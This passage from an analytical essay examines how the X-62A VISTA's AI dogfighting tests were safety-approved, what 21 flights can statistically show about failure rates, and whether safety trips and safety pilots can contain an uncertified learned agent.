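| Less than one in a million | Low | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

A midair collision falls in the category for death or loss of an aircraft. If the test made a collision more likely, reviewers could rate that hazard low only if they estimated its probability at less than one in a million. This limit applies to the whole period for which the commander accepts the risk, not to a single flight. If one approval had covered all 21 ACE flights, the average probability per flight would have had to be less than one in 21 million.

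A test programme of that size couldn't demonstrate such a figure, and the Test Center doesn't ask it to. The Center acknowledges that numerical probabilities are hard to calculate for new and unproven systems, so it also describes each level in words. The lowest level is for accidents so unlikely that reviewers may assume they won't happen. The Center's example is a test within design limits and covered by normal operating procedures.

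A dogfight in an F-16 arguably fits that description, because the aircraft was designed for such flying and the training rules are the normal procedures. Reviewers could also have treated most of the collision risk as an ordinary hazard of practice combat and counted only the extra risk the agent added. A test can therefore be fairly dangerous even if it is no riskier than normal.

It would be hard for the reviewers to leave the agent out of the assessment, because it was a new system and controlled one of the two aircraft in a nose-to-nose pass. A low rating for those flights therefore implies that they thought the precautions had reduced the agent's contribution to the collision risk to almost nothing. That may well have been reasonable with a wide planned gap, a safety pilot in the X-62A and an alert human in the F-16, but the reviewers were judging the agent together with those precautions.

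The instruction also warns that the overall risk of a test often exceeds that of any single hazard. It tells reviewers to allow for "unknown unknowns", which seems particularly apt for a neural network. Gray's remark gives the result of this judgement for ACE but not the reasoning.

The rating has practical consequences too, because it determines who can approve the test:

| Rating | Who approves the test |
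|---|---|
| Low or negligible | The squadron commander, or someone of equivalent position |
| Medium | The group commander, or someone of equivalent position |
| High | The commander of the Air Force Test Center, who may delegate the decision to the test wing's commander |

The Test Pilot School's commandant ranks as a group commander and can approve low- and medium-risk tests for the school's curriculum, including staff projects, according to the 412th Test Wing. If the school ran ACE as a staff project, the decision may have been up to Valpiani, its commandant at the time. However, the school must use the wing's regular process for anything beyond the manufacturer's flight envelope or normal procedures. Flying with an experimental agent might count as outside normal procedures, even if every manoeuvre was routine for an F-16. Under the regular process, a low risk rating would have put the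 decision at squadron level or equivalent.

In either case, the rules did not require a general's signature for a low-risk test. At Edwards, the chair's signature is enough to show that the independent review of such a test is complete.

Negligible risk is officially a subset of low risk, with a quicker review that needs only two independent reviewers. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) gives checks of non-critical software as an example of what might qualify. An AI-piloted dogfight probably would not, because the matrix never rates a possible loss of life or an aircraft as negligible, however unlikely.

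The matrix is stricter than a calculation of expected cost would be. The Test Center originally set the upper limit of negligible risk at an expected cost of $600, equivalent to a 1% chance of $60,000 in damage. A one-in-a-million chance of destroying a $30 million jet has an expected cost of $30, but the matrix rates it low rather than negligible.

### Approving 100,000 lines of changes

The ACE team changed 100,000 lines of software, an average of nearly 4,800 per flight. The total is a poor measure of how much the agents' behaviour changed, because retraining can alter millions of numbers in a network without changing any code, and some of the changed lines might belong to the software that recorded data. But with so many changes, the aircraft can rarely, if ever, have flown with exactly the same software for long.

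The Department of the Air Force counts a change in what software does as a modification, just like a change to hardware. Engineers must assess whether any change to an aircraft's configuration affects its airworthiness, so somebody had to decide whether to treat new agents one at a time or as a class.

Whether engineers could replace the AI agent without taking the X-62A outside its approved configuration probably depended on how the flight release described the aircraft. If the release had named a particular version of an agent, every retrained network would have put the aircraft outside that configuration. If it described an aircraft that could carry experimental software inside the VSS limits, which would suit an in-flight simulator, engineers could replace the agent without changing the approved configuration.

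The test safety rules are better evidence, because the Test Wing specifies how long a full review takes. The team normally sends its request three to five working days before it gives the documents to the reviewers, who then have at least three working days to read them before the board meets. That is at least six working days, not counting the time needed for corrections and approval.

AACO updated its versions within hours, and Shield AI did so between flights. A full safety review of each version could hardly have kept up unless the board had relaxed its usual timetable, so the teams must have had a quicker route for at least some of these updates.

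The Air Force Test Center allows several:

| Kind of change | Examples | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | A higher risk level, a new hazard, or conditions outside the approved plan | New independent review, then a commander senior enough for the risk |
| Minor | An extra build-up step, or a clearer wording of a precaution | Squadron commander, unless the approving commander has agreed to minor changes in advance |
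| Administrative | A clarification that doesn't affect how anyone flies the test | Test safety officer |

If the commander has agreed to minor changes in advance, an independent test safety officer only has to confirm that a change is minor and doesn't alter the risk level. The 2022 edition lists this shortcut among its main revisions. The timing was convenient for ACE, but the rules don't show that anyone introduced the shortcut with learned agents in mind.

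A safety plan written around the aircraft's limits could have allowed many new agents to fly with at most a minor change to the plan. For example, if the plan covered "an agent" fighting from certain starting positions, above a certain altitude and no closer than a certain distance, a retrained network would still be covered. Replacing simulated opponents with a crewed F-16 would not be covered unless the original plan had included both stages, because it would introduce a new way to have an accident.

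Crews must also fly each test from approved cards that set out the procedure step by step. To switch agents in the air, they would presumably have needed cards that allowed it. Crews can change the order of approved cards without seeking approval again, as long as the change doesn't disturb the planned build-up from easier to harder tests.

The trips' long record was one reason to leave them alone, and these rules were another. Altering a precaution is a typical example of a major change, so new trip limits could have sent the whole plan back to the board. The team could keep changing the agents quickly partly because it didn't change the trips that protected the crew from them.

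### Did the approval rest on the limits alone?

The release plausibly rested on the unchanged limits rather than on an examination of each agent. The documents do not require engineers to certify a component before it flies in a test, and they repeatedly allow precautions to make up for a component's weaknesses. The pace of the updates also supports this reading.

The limits can't have been enough for the safety approval, however, because the known VSS trips don't detect an impending collision. To approve a head-on pass, a board would also have needed to rely on the planned distances, the flying rules and the pilots in both aircraft.

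Approval probably also depended on the agents, since the teams checked them in simulation before flight. The Test Center's instruction encourages teams to set criteria for when to continue and when to stop. If ACE's safety plan made the simulation checks a condition of flight, each new agent had to pass them, though they were much less demanding than certification would be. If the checks were only the developers' own practice, approval would have depended almost entirely on the safeguards around the agent.

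The rules also restrict rapid updates. When something unexpected affects the safety of a test, such as a breach of a safety limit or a result worse than predicted in simulation, the team must stop and consult an independent safety officer. If the officer confirms the problem, only the commander who approved the test, or someone more senior, can let the affected part resume.

Most of the "many deviations" from simulation that Valpiani mentioned may have been harmless or within the range the team had planned for. For example, an agent that turns slightly wider than predicted deviates from the simulation without endangering anyone. A safety trip isn't necessarily unexpected either. If the plan lists trips as a precaution, a trip at the right moment means that the precaution worked. But frequent trips could meet another of the Test Center's criteria for stopping, which is a hazard that occurs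 much more often than expected.

A team can change its agents quickly as long as the agents behave roughly as expected. Unexpected behaviour slows approval, even though nobody has inspected the network.

### Was machine learning ever prohibited?

Kohler cites no rule to support the statement that machine learning had been "historically prohibited". The airworthiness policy and the two Test Center instructions that applied during the flights contain no such ban and don't mention machine learning. The summaries of changes in the 2022 editions don't suggest that a ban had just been lifted.

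The statement makes more sense as a description of practice than as evidence of a formal ban, though there could have been one elsewhere, for example in the requirements of a particular aircraft programme. If engineers can't show that a learned controller meets the criteria, and nothing independent can stop it, an official has little basis for accepting the risk, so the software would stay on the ground even if no rule named it.

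Kohler gave two reasons, high risk and a lack of independent control. Both support this reading because they concern the arrangements for a flight, which a team can improve without changing the software.

The Air Force had also been willing to fly the L1 adaptive control law on the same aircraft in 2016. L1 adjusted itself in flight, which made it in one respect harder to predict than a network with fixed weights. Kohler might not count L1 as machine learning, however.

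If this reading is right, ACE found a way to take learned agents through an existing authorisation process without overturning a rule, using an aircraft unusually well suited to that process.

### Changes since the flights

The Department of the Air Force has since tried to make these approvals faster. In April 2024, it reported that large aircraft programmes had needed repeated, time-consuming decisions to accept risk during testing. Under the new approach, senior acquisition officials would accept a design's inherent risks once, before its first flight, and test organisations would then manage the risks of the tests.

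The same document describes a separate route for experiments, in which organisations such as the Air Force Research Laboratory or the Test Center would assess the risk, accept it and approve the flight themselves. The amount of scrutiny would depend on how much data existed and what the experiment was for. The department expected the wider reforms to cut the laboratory's airworthiness workload by 50 to 75%. A future experiment like ACE could benefit, but keeping the reviewers independent would matter more because the organisations running the experiments would do all three tasks.

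The department published a new edition of its airworthiness policy on 30 June 2025. On 18 September 2025, the Air Force Test Center issued a memorandum giving the new policy precedence over the center's 2020 instruction wherever the two conflict. The memorandum also let the center's chief engineers issue some flight releases themselves, a quicker route open only to modifications that met every section of MIL-HDBK-516C. The director of engineering still had to approve all other releases, which would have included any for an agent that failed even one section.

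The memorandum was due to expire after a year, or sooner if the Test Center rewrote its instruction, so a later document may now govern who can sign.

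## What was flown, what was recorded and what the numbers can support

The Defense Department counts 21 ACE test flights of the X-62A between December 2022 and September 2023. Nobody has reported an accident on any of them. That is a good result for a test programme, but 21 flights are far too few to show that an agent rarely fails, and the Air Force and DARPA have published little about what happened on those flights.

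### The flight record

| Date | Flights | Opponent | Task | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 12, shared by ACE and AACO | Simulated | ACE: dogfights. AACO: basic flying, navigation and long-range fights | No major problems, some differences from simulation |
| April 2023 | No separate figure | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| September 2023 | No separate figure; two weeks of flying | Crewed F-16 | Defensive, offensive and nose-to-nose dogfights | Agents "performed well"; pilots did not use the safety switch; winner withheld |
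| Late 2023 to spring 2024 | Perhaps two dozen | Not reported in detail | More dogfights | Some agents beat human pilots |
| 2 May 2024 | 1 | Crewed F-16 | Dogfight test points with Frank Kendall aboard | Neither occupant touched the controls |
| Rest of 2024 | No figure | Not reported | More combat manoeuvres | Not reported |

The upgraded aircraft had to pass tests before any agent flew it. Chris Cotting, the Test Pilot School's director of research, explained in Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* that flights in autumn 2022 first checked that the F-16's original flight controls still worked with the new equipment installed. The team then tested how well the X-62A could imitate an MQ-20 drone, a Learjet 25 and an F-16. Imitating an F-16 gives every agent the same standard aircraft to fly, without the quirks of one particular jet.

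The Air Force Research Laboratory dates the 12 agent flights to 1–16 December. Breaking Defense reports that a pilot first handed control to an AI system on 9 December, and that the jet took off again less than two hours later to test a completely different one. The team had planned to start on 1 December, so the official dates probably describe the test period rather than the days agents flew.

The number of flights is also slightly uncertain. Terry Wilson, who managed AACO, said that by 16 December ACE had flown about eight sorties and AACO about six, or about 14 in total, but a flight that carried agents from both programs might have been counted twice. The official count of 12 is consistent with the schedule, since Cotting said the aircraft could fly twice a day and there were six weekdays from 9 to 16 December.

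Aerospace Testing International reports that an AI flew the aircraft for more than 17 hours that month. That averages about 85 minutes for each of the 12 flights, longer than Kendall's entire flight in 2024, so the figure may be total time in the air, including takeoffs and landings. Trimble's *Four AI Agents Tested For First Time On X-62A* links the 17 hours to ACE's four teams alone and describes the hours as a single period. That can't be literally right, because DARPA wrote that ACE's flights took several days.

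Cotting also described a typical flight. The pilot in the back seat flies to the planned altitude and speed. The person in front loads the simulated aircraft, and the pilot engages it. The person in front then uses a tablet to load an agent. Pressing a button in the cockpit hands over control. At the time, only three people were qualified to sit in the back.

After routine inspections early in 2023, the X-62A flew with agents again in April and September. Valpiani said students at the Test Pilot School played a major role in designing the September dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all 21 flights came before those dogfights, but the Defense Department's dates for the flights include September. The department is the better source for its own total.

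The 21 flights may or may not include AACO's December flights. If they don't, and ACE flew about eight times that month, about 13 flights remain for April and September together. If they include all 12 December flights, nine remain. Nobody has published how many of the flights included a dogfight against the crewed F-16.

In May 2024, Copp reported about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight in September 2023. That figure is close to the official 21, so the two counts might include some of the same flights. If they don't, agents had flown the X-62A about 45 times by then. DARPA confirms that combat demonstrations continued in 2024 but gives no total.

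Hatch and Kozaitis write in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that neither Kendall nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the entire test flight. That would mean the agent also took off and landed, which no account of ACE describes. They presumably meant the part of the flight when the agent was in control.

### The results that nobody published

Officials declined to give the agents' win–loss ratio for "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024). Hefron, ACE's manager, added that asking who won misses the nuance of the testing, which was meant to show that a team could test such agents safely. In Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), Valpiani said only that the agents had performed well in general.

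Other people have been less guarded. DefenseScoop reports that in December 2023 Kendall described a DARPA briefing on combat between crewed and uncrewed fighters, and said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He did not say whether the fights were real or simulated. Copp wrote five months later that some of the AI versions on the X-62A were already beating human pilots. Brandon Tseng, a co-founder of Shield AI, told The War Zone that the company's agent wins 99.9% of its engagements, but didn't identify the opponents. A figure that precise would require at least a thousand fights, so it almost certainly comes mainly from simulation.

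The agents probably won some of the real dogfights, and perhaps most of them. An exact score would mean little without the starting positions, because many of the fights began with one aircraft at a deliberate disadvantage. It would also be almost no evidence of safety, since an agent could win every fight by flying in a way that would eventually kill someone.

For judging safety, the more important gap is in the record of interventions:

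| Event | What officials or reporters have said |
|---|---|
| Accident | None reported |
| Violation of the training rules | None during the test campaign |
| Takeover by a safety pilot | None during the dogfights |
| Automatic safety trip | No count published |
| Fight stopped early by a call from the crew | No count published |

Shield AI has disclosed two of the limits that would end a fight: an altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft. It calls "near-zero" safety violations a top priority, a more cautious phrase than "no violations", but doesn't say how many fights were stopped at either limit. Copp reported that the jets came within 1,000 feet of each other on Kendall's flight, which suggests that they at least got close to the separation limit, though that figure could easily be rounded.

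Officials also have not published the number of engagements, the hours flown by each team's agent, or any measurement of how much the flights differed from the simulations. Some of these figures might help an adversary, but it is harder to see how a count of safety trips alone would.

### What the unused safety switch covers

In the Air Force's announcement, Kohler wrote that the safety pilots did not have to use the safety switch "at any point during the dogfights over Edwards". The dogfights against the F-16 took place in September 2023, so his statement does not cover the flights in December 2022 and April 2023. It therefore does not establish the often-repeated claim that the safety pilots never had to take over from the AI during ACE's 21 flights.

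The wider version may still be true. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Hefron said the pilots never had to take control during the run-up to the dogfights, and Defense News places a similar remark next to the total of 21 flights. But both outlets were covering the same press briefing, so they don't confirm each other. One of them also put the 21 flights in the wrong period, so it is weak evidence of which flights the remark was about.

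The difference matters because the earlier flights were more likely to need a takeover. The agents were flying a real fighter for the first time, and Shield AI's pilots found its agent too aggressive. An absence of takeovers in September, after nine months of corrections, is good evidence that the corrections helped, but it doesn't show how the agents behaved before they were made.

### Was it a first?

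Kohler also called ACE the "first-ever use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems". This is too broad unless "autonomy" is read narrowly. In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network in its flight control system. The network learned during the flight and adjusted the controls to compensate for simulated failures, such as a stuck control surface. This was flight-critical by any ordinary definition, because a bad adjustment could have made the aircraft unstable.

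The L1 adaptive control law is a less clear example because people disagree about whether to call it machine learning. It adapts in flight, but developers do not train it on examples beforehand. It continuously estimates how far the aircraft's behaviour departs from its predicted behaviour, then filters the estimate and uses it to correct the controls. According to Norris, L1 flew on a small uncrewed aircraft in 2006, on a NASA scale model in 2009 and on a crewed Learjet in 2015, a year before its flights on VISTA.

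NASA's network and L1 did a different job from the ACE agents. A simplified adaptive control law has the form

δ = *C*(*r*, *x*, θ),

where *r* is the manoeuvre that the pilot asks for, *x* is the state of the aircraft, δ is the set of control-surface positions, and θ is a set of numbers that the system adjusts during the flight. The pilot still chooses *r*. In ACE, the agent chose it:

*r* = π(*o*),

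where *o* is what the agent observes and π is its policy. Conventional software then carried out the request.

The two kinds of system also fail differently. A bad value of θ can make an aircraft unstable within seconds, even if the pilot only wants to fly straight and level, while a stable aircraft can still fly into the ground or another jet if *r* is badly chosen. The NASA network was closer to the controls than the ACE agents were, but the agents had much more influence over where the aircraft went.

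Software had also chosen manoeuvres before ACE. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system decides when to pull up, and Search mentions Death Claw, an automatic gun run for attacking ground targets from an F-16. Both relied on conventional control methods. ACE added a learned policy that chose the manoeuvres of a full-sized fighter.

Valpiani said in DARPA's video that December 2022 was the first time machine learning agents had controlled the flight path of fighter aircraft. The NASA, L1 and Death Claw flights don't contradict this. The Defense Department's claim to the first dogfight between an AI and a human in real aircraft is also plausible. Search, writing in 2025, knew of no other high-performance aircraft that had flown autonomous air combat.

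### What 21 clean flights can show

Suppose that all 21 flights were free of some unwanted event, such as a takeover by the safety pilot. Suppose also that the event had the same chance *p* of happening on each flight, and that the flights were independent. The chance of seeing no events would then be

(1 − *p*)²¹.

If the rate *p* were 13.3% per flight, the chance of a clean record over 21 flights would be 5%. The clean record therefore rules out rates above about 13%, with 95% confidence. The real rate might have been far lower, such as one in a thousand or one in a million, but 21 flights are too few to distinguish between these.

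The same calculation shows how quickly the evidence weakens when fewer flights count:

| Flights without an event | Highest rate compatible with them, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5, about one team's share if four teams split the 21 equally | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 45, if Copp's two dozen flights were additional | 6% |
| 299 | 1% |

Safety targets for aircraft are usually rates per hour. If events happen at random at a rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 5% gives

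*T* ≈ 3/λ.

To show that the rate is below one in a million hours, a tester would need about three million hours without an event, or about 4.7 million with one event. For system failures that could destroy an airliner, designers aim for a stricter limit of less than one in a billion flight hours.

At 85 minutes per flight, 21 flights would total about 30 hours. If no event occurred in that time, the flights would rule out rates above roughly one every ten hours. If the X-62A made two such flights every day of the year, it would reach three million hours in about 2,900 years. The Air Force is converting six more F-16s to fly with agents under a program called VENOM. At the same pace per jet, those six would need nearly 500 years.

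The bound is based on flights, although each contained many test points, because test points on the same flight are not independent. They share the same weather, data link and aircraft, and often the same agent, so a data link fault that affected one would probably affect the others. If there were ten per flight, counting them separately would give 210 clean test points and lower the bound from 13% to 1.4%, but ten test points in one afternoon provide much less evidence than ten separate trials.

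Besides the flights, there is evidence from simulation, where Shield AI's agents fought millions of dogfights a day. If each lasted five minutes, even one million a day would provide three million hours in about five weeks. But those hours only count towards a real failure rate if the simulator reproduces whatever would cause the failure. A simulator that leaves out data-link faults can't show how an agent responds to one, however long it runs.

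A small number of flights is therefore more useful for testing the simulator than for counting accidents. Each flight produces thousands of measurements of speed, position and load factor, which engineers can compare with the simulator's predictions. An AACO official gave testing the simulator as a reason for the December flights, telling the Air Force Research Laboratory that it was critical to validate the difference between the simulator and live flight. Thirty hours of close agreement would be evidence that the simulator is accurate, at least for the conditions flown. ACE may have this evidence, but officials have described the differences only in general terms.

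### Why the flights are not one sample

The 13% figure is also too favorable, because it would hold only if the 21 flights were repeated trials of the same agent. The agents changed almost daily, and the crew could switch between them in flight, so several agents might have flown for a few minutes each on a single flight.

Pooling the flights would be reasonable if every change had made the agents safer, because the early flights would then understate the final version's safety. Some changes probably did, such as the limit on closing speed that Shield AI added after pilots complained. But retraining adjusts a whole network, so an agent that learns to approach more slowly might also get worse at managing altitude, and testers can't rule that out without testing it again. The final version of each agent may have flown only once or twice, and an agent that fails on 95% of flights still has a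 5% chance of completing a single flight without failing.

The team also chose the conditions, as any responsible test team would. It tried easier fights before harder ones and flew only agents that had done well in simulation, against a human who was following the training rules. An average over all these flights may understate the risk of the more dangerous ones. If only three of the 21 flights included nose-to-nose passes, for example, the upper bound on the chance of an event during that kind of flight would be 63%, regardless of how the other 18 went.

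The safeguards create a different problem. Let *q* be the chance that, on a given flight, the agent makes an error that would cause an accident if nothing intervened, and let *s* be the share of those errors that the trips and pilots catch. The chance of an accident is then

*q*(1 − *s*).

If an agent makes such an error on one flight in ten and safeguards catch 99% of them, the chance of an accident is 0.1% per flight, and the chance of completing 21 flights without one is 98%. An agent that makes the error on one flight in a thousand, with no safeguards, has the same chance. The accident record is therefore not enough to tell the two agents apart, although the first makes the error a hundred times as often.

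A count of interventions could help distinguish an agent that needs rescuing on about one flight in ten from one that needs it on about one in a thousand. The first would have only an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without a rescue, while the second would have a 98% chance. The missing number of safety trips therefore matters more than the missing score. The clean record would be some evidence about the agents if the trips never operated, but mostly evidence that the trips work if they operated twenty times.

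Even then, the count would need some explanation, because a trip can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have ended harmlessly. The most useful record would list each trip and takeover with the agent's version, the limit reached and an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The test team probably has most of this information already.

### Conditions that the flights left out

A failure rate measured under one set of conditions does not carry over to others, however many flights support it. Search lists four things missing from VISTA's flights: real sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries, and missions other than air-to-air combat. The list describes the aircraft during ACE, and later tests have addressed some of these gaps.

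Real sensors fail in ways that a data link does not. A radar warning receiver can report a threat that isn't there, radar measurements of a target's distance or speed can be ambiguous, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft that doesn't stand out against the sky. An agent that has always received its opponent's position from the opponent over a data link has had no practice handling these failures.

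Jamming would cause further trouble because it can interrupt both the link and the satellite navigation that supplies the positions sent over it. Without GPS, an aircraft falls back on inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations and gradually drifts. Search gives a drift of 0.8 nautical miles per hour or worse. If the error grew steadily at that rate, it would reach 500 feet, the usual minimum distance between aircraft in practice combat, after about six minutes. Two jets reporting drifting positions could misjudge the distance between them by more than that. No public account of ACE describes a flight in which the team deliberately cut or corrupted the link.

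The weapons were simulated, so a bad shot had no consequences, and the opponent was usually the only other aircraft to shoot at. The flights could test whether an agent obeyed restrictions on where and when to fire, but they were a poor test of whether it would pick out the right target among several aircraft, some of them friendly. In April 2024, Hefron told Breaking Defense that having a human and an AI pilot fight on the same side was still a future milestone for ACE.

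Every flight also had a safety pilot on board, and there is no account of an agent taking off, landing or handling an engine failure. An uncrewed aircraft would ordinarily have to be able to do all three.

### Have Remy: dodging missiles

The X-62A has since flown with agents trained for other tasks. In the 2025 project Have Remy, Lockheed Martin's agents dodged simulated missiles. Test Pilot School students defined the scenario and helped shape the training. The agents practised on billions of simulated missions, then flew more than 100 test points on the real aircraft. The Aviationist notes that the number of flights is unclear from Lockheed Martin's announcement.

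Lockheed Martin called the transfer from simulation to flight "robust", although in the same project an agent unexpectedly put the aircraft into a dive. Both descriptions can be fair, because the agent may have evaded the missile on most test points, possibly including that one. Whether the dive counts as a failure depends on the testers' criteria. Unless they set those criteria before the flight, it is tempting to leave anything that ended well out of the failure count.

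The choice also changes the numbers. If there were exactly 100 independent test points, the 95% upper bound on the event rate would be 3% per test point with no events and 4.7% with one. The difference isn't large, but recording an event also gives engineers something specific to investigate.

Have Remy's most useful addition may have been its monitoring software. The students gave feedback on algorithms that measured how closely the agents' behaviour in flight matched their behaviour in simulation. That comparison would let a few flights support a larger body of simulated evidence. Lockheed Martin has not published how close the match was, or how well the software detected the manoeuvre that surprised the crew.

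### Have Heat: following a real sensor

Have Heat dealt with the most obvious gap in ACE. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* dates it to April 2026. The X-62A carried a Legion Pod, which finds and tracks aircraft by their infrared radiation, and an agent used the pod's data to intercept a T-38 jet trainer. According to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights. The team integrated the agents and completed ground tests in three months.

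For the first time on the X-62A, an agent flew towards a real aircraft using tracking from an infrared pod on its own jet instead of position reports from the target. Because the pod did the tracking, the agent apparently received information about the target rather than raw infrared images. An error in the pod's tracking could still mislead the agent.

An intercept is also easier than a dogfight, because a target that flies predictably is much easier to keep in view than one that turns hard at close range. The agent had to bring the X-62A into a good tactical position, and Lockheed Martin does not mention the T-38 trying to escape or fight back.

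Lockheed Martin reports 27 successful intercepts but not the number of attempts. If every attempt succeeded and the attempts were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 10.5% per intercept. Counting the eight flights instead gives an upper bound of 31% per flight. These bounds are in the same range as those for ACE, but the eight flights can't be combined with ACE's 21 because the agents, tasks and data sources were all different.

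A parallel project, Have Holidays, put another developer's agent on the aircraft and tested stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Kohler gives no numbers for the project. The next stage of the X-62A's upgrade will add a PhantomStrike radar, which should give agents a second kind of sensor. Each new sensor makes the tests more realistic but also changes what the agent observes, so evidence from agents that flew without it will only partly apply to agents that use it.

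## Whether containing an uncertified agent amounts to certifying it

No realistic number of test flights can show that an agent almost never makes a dangerous error. A supporter of the X-62A's approach could reply that nobody needs to show this, as long as something else reliably keeps the agent's errors from causing an accident.

Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations where mistakes have serious consequences, traces it to work by Sha in 2001. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simpler, verified controller whenever the system nears the edge of its safe envelope. On the X-62A, the agent is the unverified controller, the VSS trips serve as the decision module, and the safety pilot fills the role of the verified controller. The match is imperfect because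 engineers can't verify a pilot the way they verify software.

### The containment argument

The best case for certifying an aircraft on this basis has four premises:

1. The safeguards observe every dangerous condition that the agent could bring about.
2. They act while recovery is still possible.
3. They work independently of the agent.
4. Engineers can assure them by ordinary methods.

If all four are true, testers can show that the aircraft is safe without showing that the agent is correct. Before the agent could cause an accident, the aircraft would have to enter a condition that the safeguards detect and correct in time. Retraining the agent would not change this, which is much of the argument's appeal to a team that updates its agents within hours.

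Air forces already do something similar with human pilots. Nobody can inspect a pilot's brain, but many F-16s carry an automatic system that pulls up if the pilot is about to hit the ground. Valpiani, the Test Pilot School's commandant during ACE, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that collision avoidance on the F-16 had saved a number of lives. But that system is a backup for a pilot whom the air force has trained and examined for years and expects to avoid the ground without help. In the containment argument, safety depends entirely on the safeguards.

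### Dangers that the monitors miss

The known VSS trips monitor the aircraft's own state, while the safety pilot watches for nearby aircraft. This doesn't refute the first premise, because a safeguard need not be automatic. A pilot looking out of the canopy can also recognise dangers that nobody anticipated when setting the limits.

Relying on the pilot as a safeguard works well for a test at Edwards, but a case for certification would then rest partly on the pilot's attention. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a hypothetical formation flight, Have Leash, and listed ways the pilot might fail as a safeguard. For example, the agent's behaviour might distract the pilot, or the pilot might have too much to do, fixate on one target or lose consciousness under high g.

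Software could take over some of the lookout. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* reports a test of a collision filter on a model of the X-62A built from flight-test data. The model included time delays that the simpler equations used to design the filter left out. But Guardrails, the filter that later flew on the real X-62A, had no function for avoiding nearby aircraft, which Singletary and colleagues list as future work.

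A dogfight is also much harder for a collision monitor than formation flying. In Have Leash, the lead aircraft flies a planned manoeuvre and stays within known bounds, so software can work out roughly where it will be in a few seconds. An opponent in a dogfight tries to be unpredictable. If the other aircraft can make a level turn at up to *n* g, a simple upper estimate of how far it can get from its straight path in *t* seconds is

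½*g*√(*n*² − 1) *t*².

In three seconds, a level 2 g turn moves an aircraft about 250 feet off its straight path, and a 9 g turn moves it about 1,300 feet. A monitor that allowed for 9 g would break off many passes that would not have ended in a collision, while one that allowed for only 2 g would miss some that would.

Some dangers don't depend on how the aircraft is flying. An agent with real weapons could stay within every speed and angle limit and still shoot at a friendly aircraft. ACE avoided this danger by simulating the weapons. Have Leash avoided other dangers by flying only in daylight and good weather, with no hostile action, and by having the safety pilot take over if other traffic came close.

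Restrictions like these make it feasible to observe "every" dangerous condition because they reduce the number of such conditions. An aircraft in service would face many more. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that combine learned software with physical parts, argues that testing and verification before deployment can't guarantee that such a system will meet only situations its designers anticipated. The paper therefore recommends monitoring during operation, but the designers of the monitors also have to anticipate what to look for.

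### Room to recover

The second premise fits the X-62A best, at least for loss of control, because the aircraft's restricted envelope leaves the safety pilot room to recover. Valpiani told Prince that the X-62A's boundaries let the school test software that might perform poorly while aircraft and crew were "never really at risk".

The VSS keeps a margin between the aircraft and its own limits, but not between the aircraft and another jet. Whether there is time to avoid a collision depends on where the two aircraft start and what they do next. Hobbs and colleagues found that Have Leash needed a check before anyone engaged the network, to confirm that the aircraft was far enough from the geofence and the lead for the filter to protect it. ACE's planners could ensure enough distance for the first pass of a dogfight but not for later ones.

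A defender of containment could require larger minimum distances, a higher altitude floor and slower closing speeds until there was always enough room. I expect this would work, but it would make the agent less useful.

Singletary and colleagues saw a mild version of this in flight, when Guardrails began to intervene well before the X-62A reached the altitude floor. They consider this a limitation because they want aircraft to be able to operate at the edge of what is safe.

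### What the agent and its safeguards share

Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as completely independent of the controller it supervises. In Have Leash, however, even the trip monitor would have received the same position reports as the neural network and the filter. They list loss of GPS, communications or other sensing as common causes, each of which could lead to several hazards. For example, a sensor that reads angle of attack too low could lead an agent to pull harder and also keep the trip that should stop it from detecting the problem.

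Even a small overlap in the causes of failure matters. If two safeguards each fail on one flight in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on one flight in a million. If 5% of the failures have a shared cause that disables both, they fail together on about one flight in 20,000, or about fifty times as often.

Shared computers and power supplies raise the same problem, and the public accounts of the X-62A don't explain how far its designers separated them. If the four channels of VISTA's monitor all run the same program, they share any mistake in it. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main shared-failure concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on run-time assurance for autonomous systems, also favours combining different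 algorithms or types of sensor.

The safety pilot's eyes are a different type of sensor, which is a strength of the X-62A. But the pilot is not fully independent of the agent, because an agent that pulls too hard could make the pilot black out. The automatic limit on load factor protects the pilot as well as the airframe, so if that limit failed, the aircraft could lose the pilot as a safeguard at the same time.

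The best reply is that every aircraft has shared sensors and power supplies, and engineers already know how to deal with them by installing duplicates, separating the wiring and comparing readings. An agent does not necessarily make this harder.

That is mostly right, but engineers can work out from a conventional controller's code what it will do with a missing or false reading. With a neural network, they mostly have to find out by testing it. If the same false reading also stops the trips from triggering, safety depends on how the agent responds. Engineers would then need evidence about the agent's behaviour, which the containment argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

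### Thirty years on one airframe

A trip compares a measurement with a limit. Engineers can write a requirement for each limit, trace it to the code and test it, so the fourth premise is plausible for the trips themselves. The U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* also credits the aircraft with "30 years of demonstrated onboard safety protections".

That thirty-year record comes from one heavily modified F-16. It can't transfer to a different aircraft, which would stall at different angles, bear different loads and recover differently, and so would need its own limits and tests. The method can transfer, though. Hobbs and colleagues note that Calspan's Learjet has a similar system with different limits, so the approach already works on two quite different airframes.

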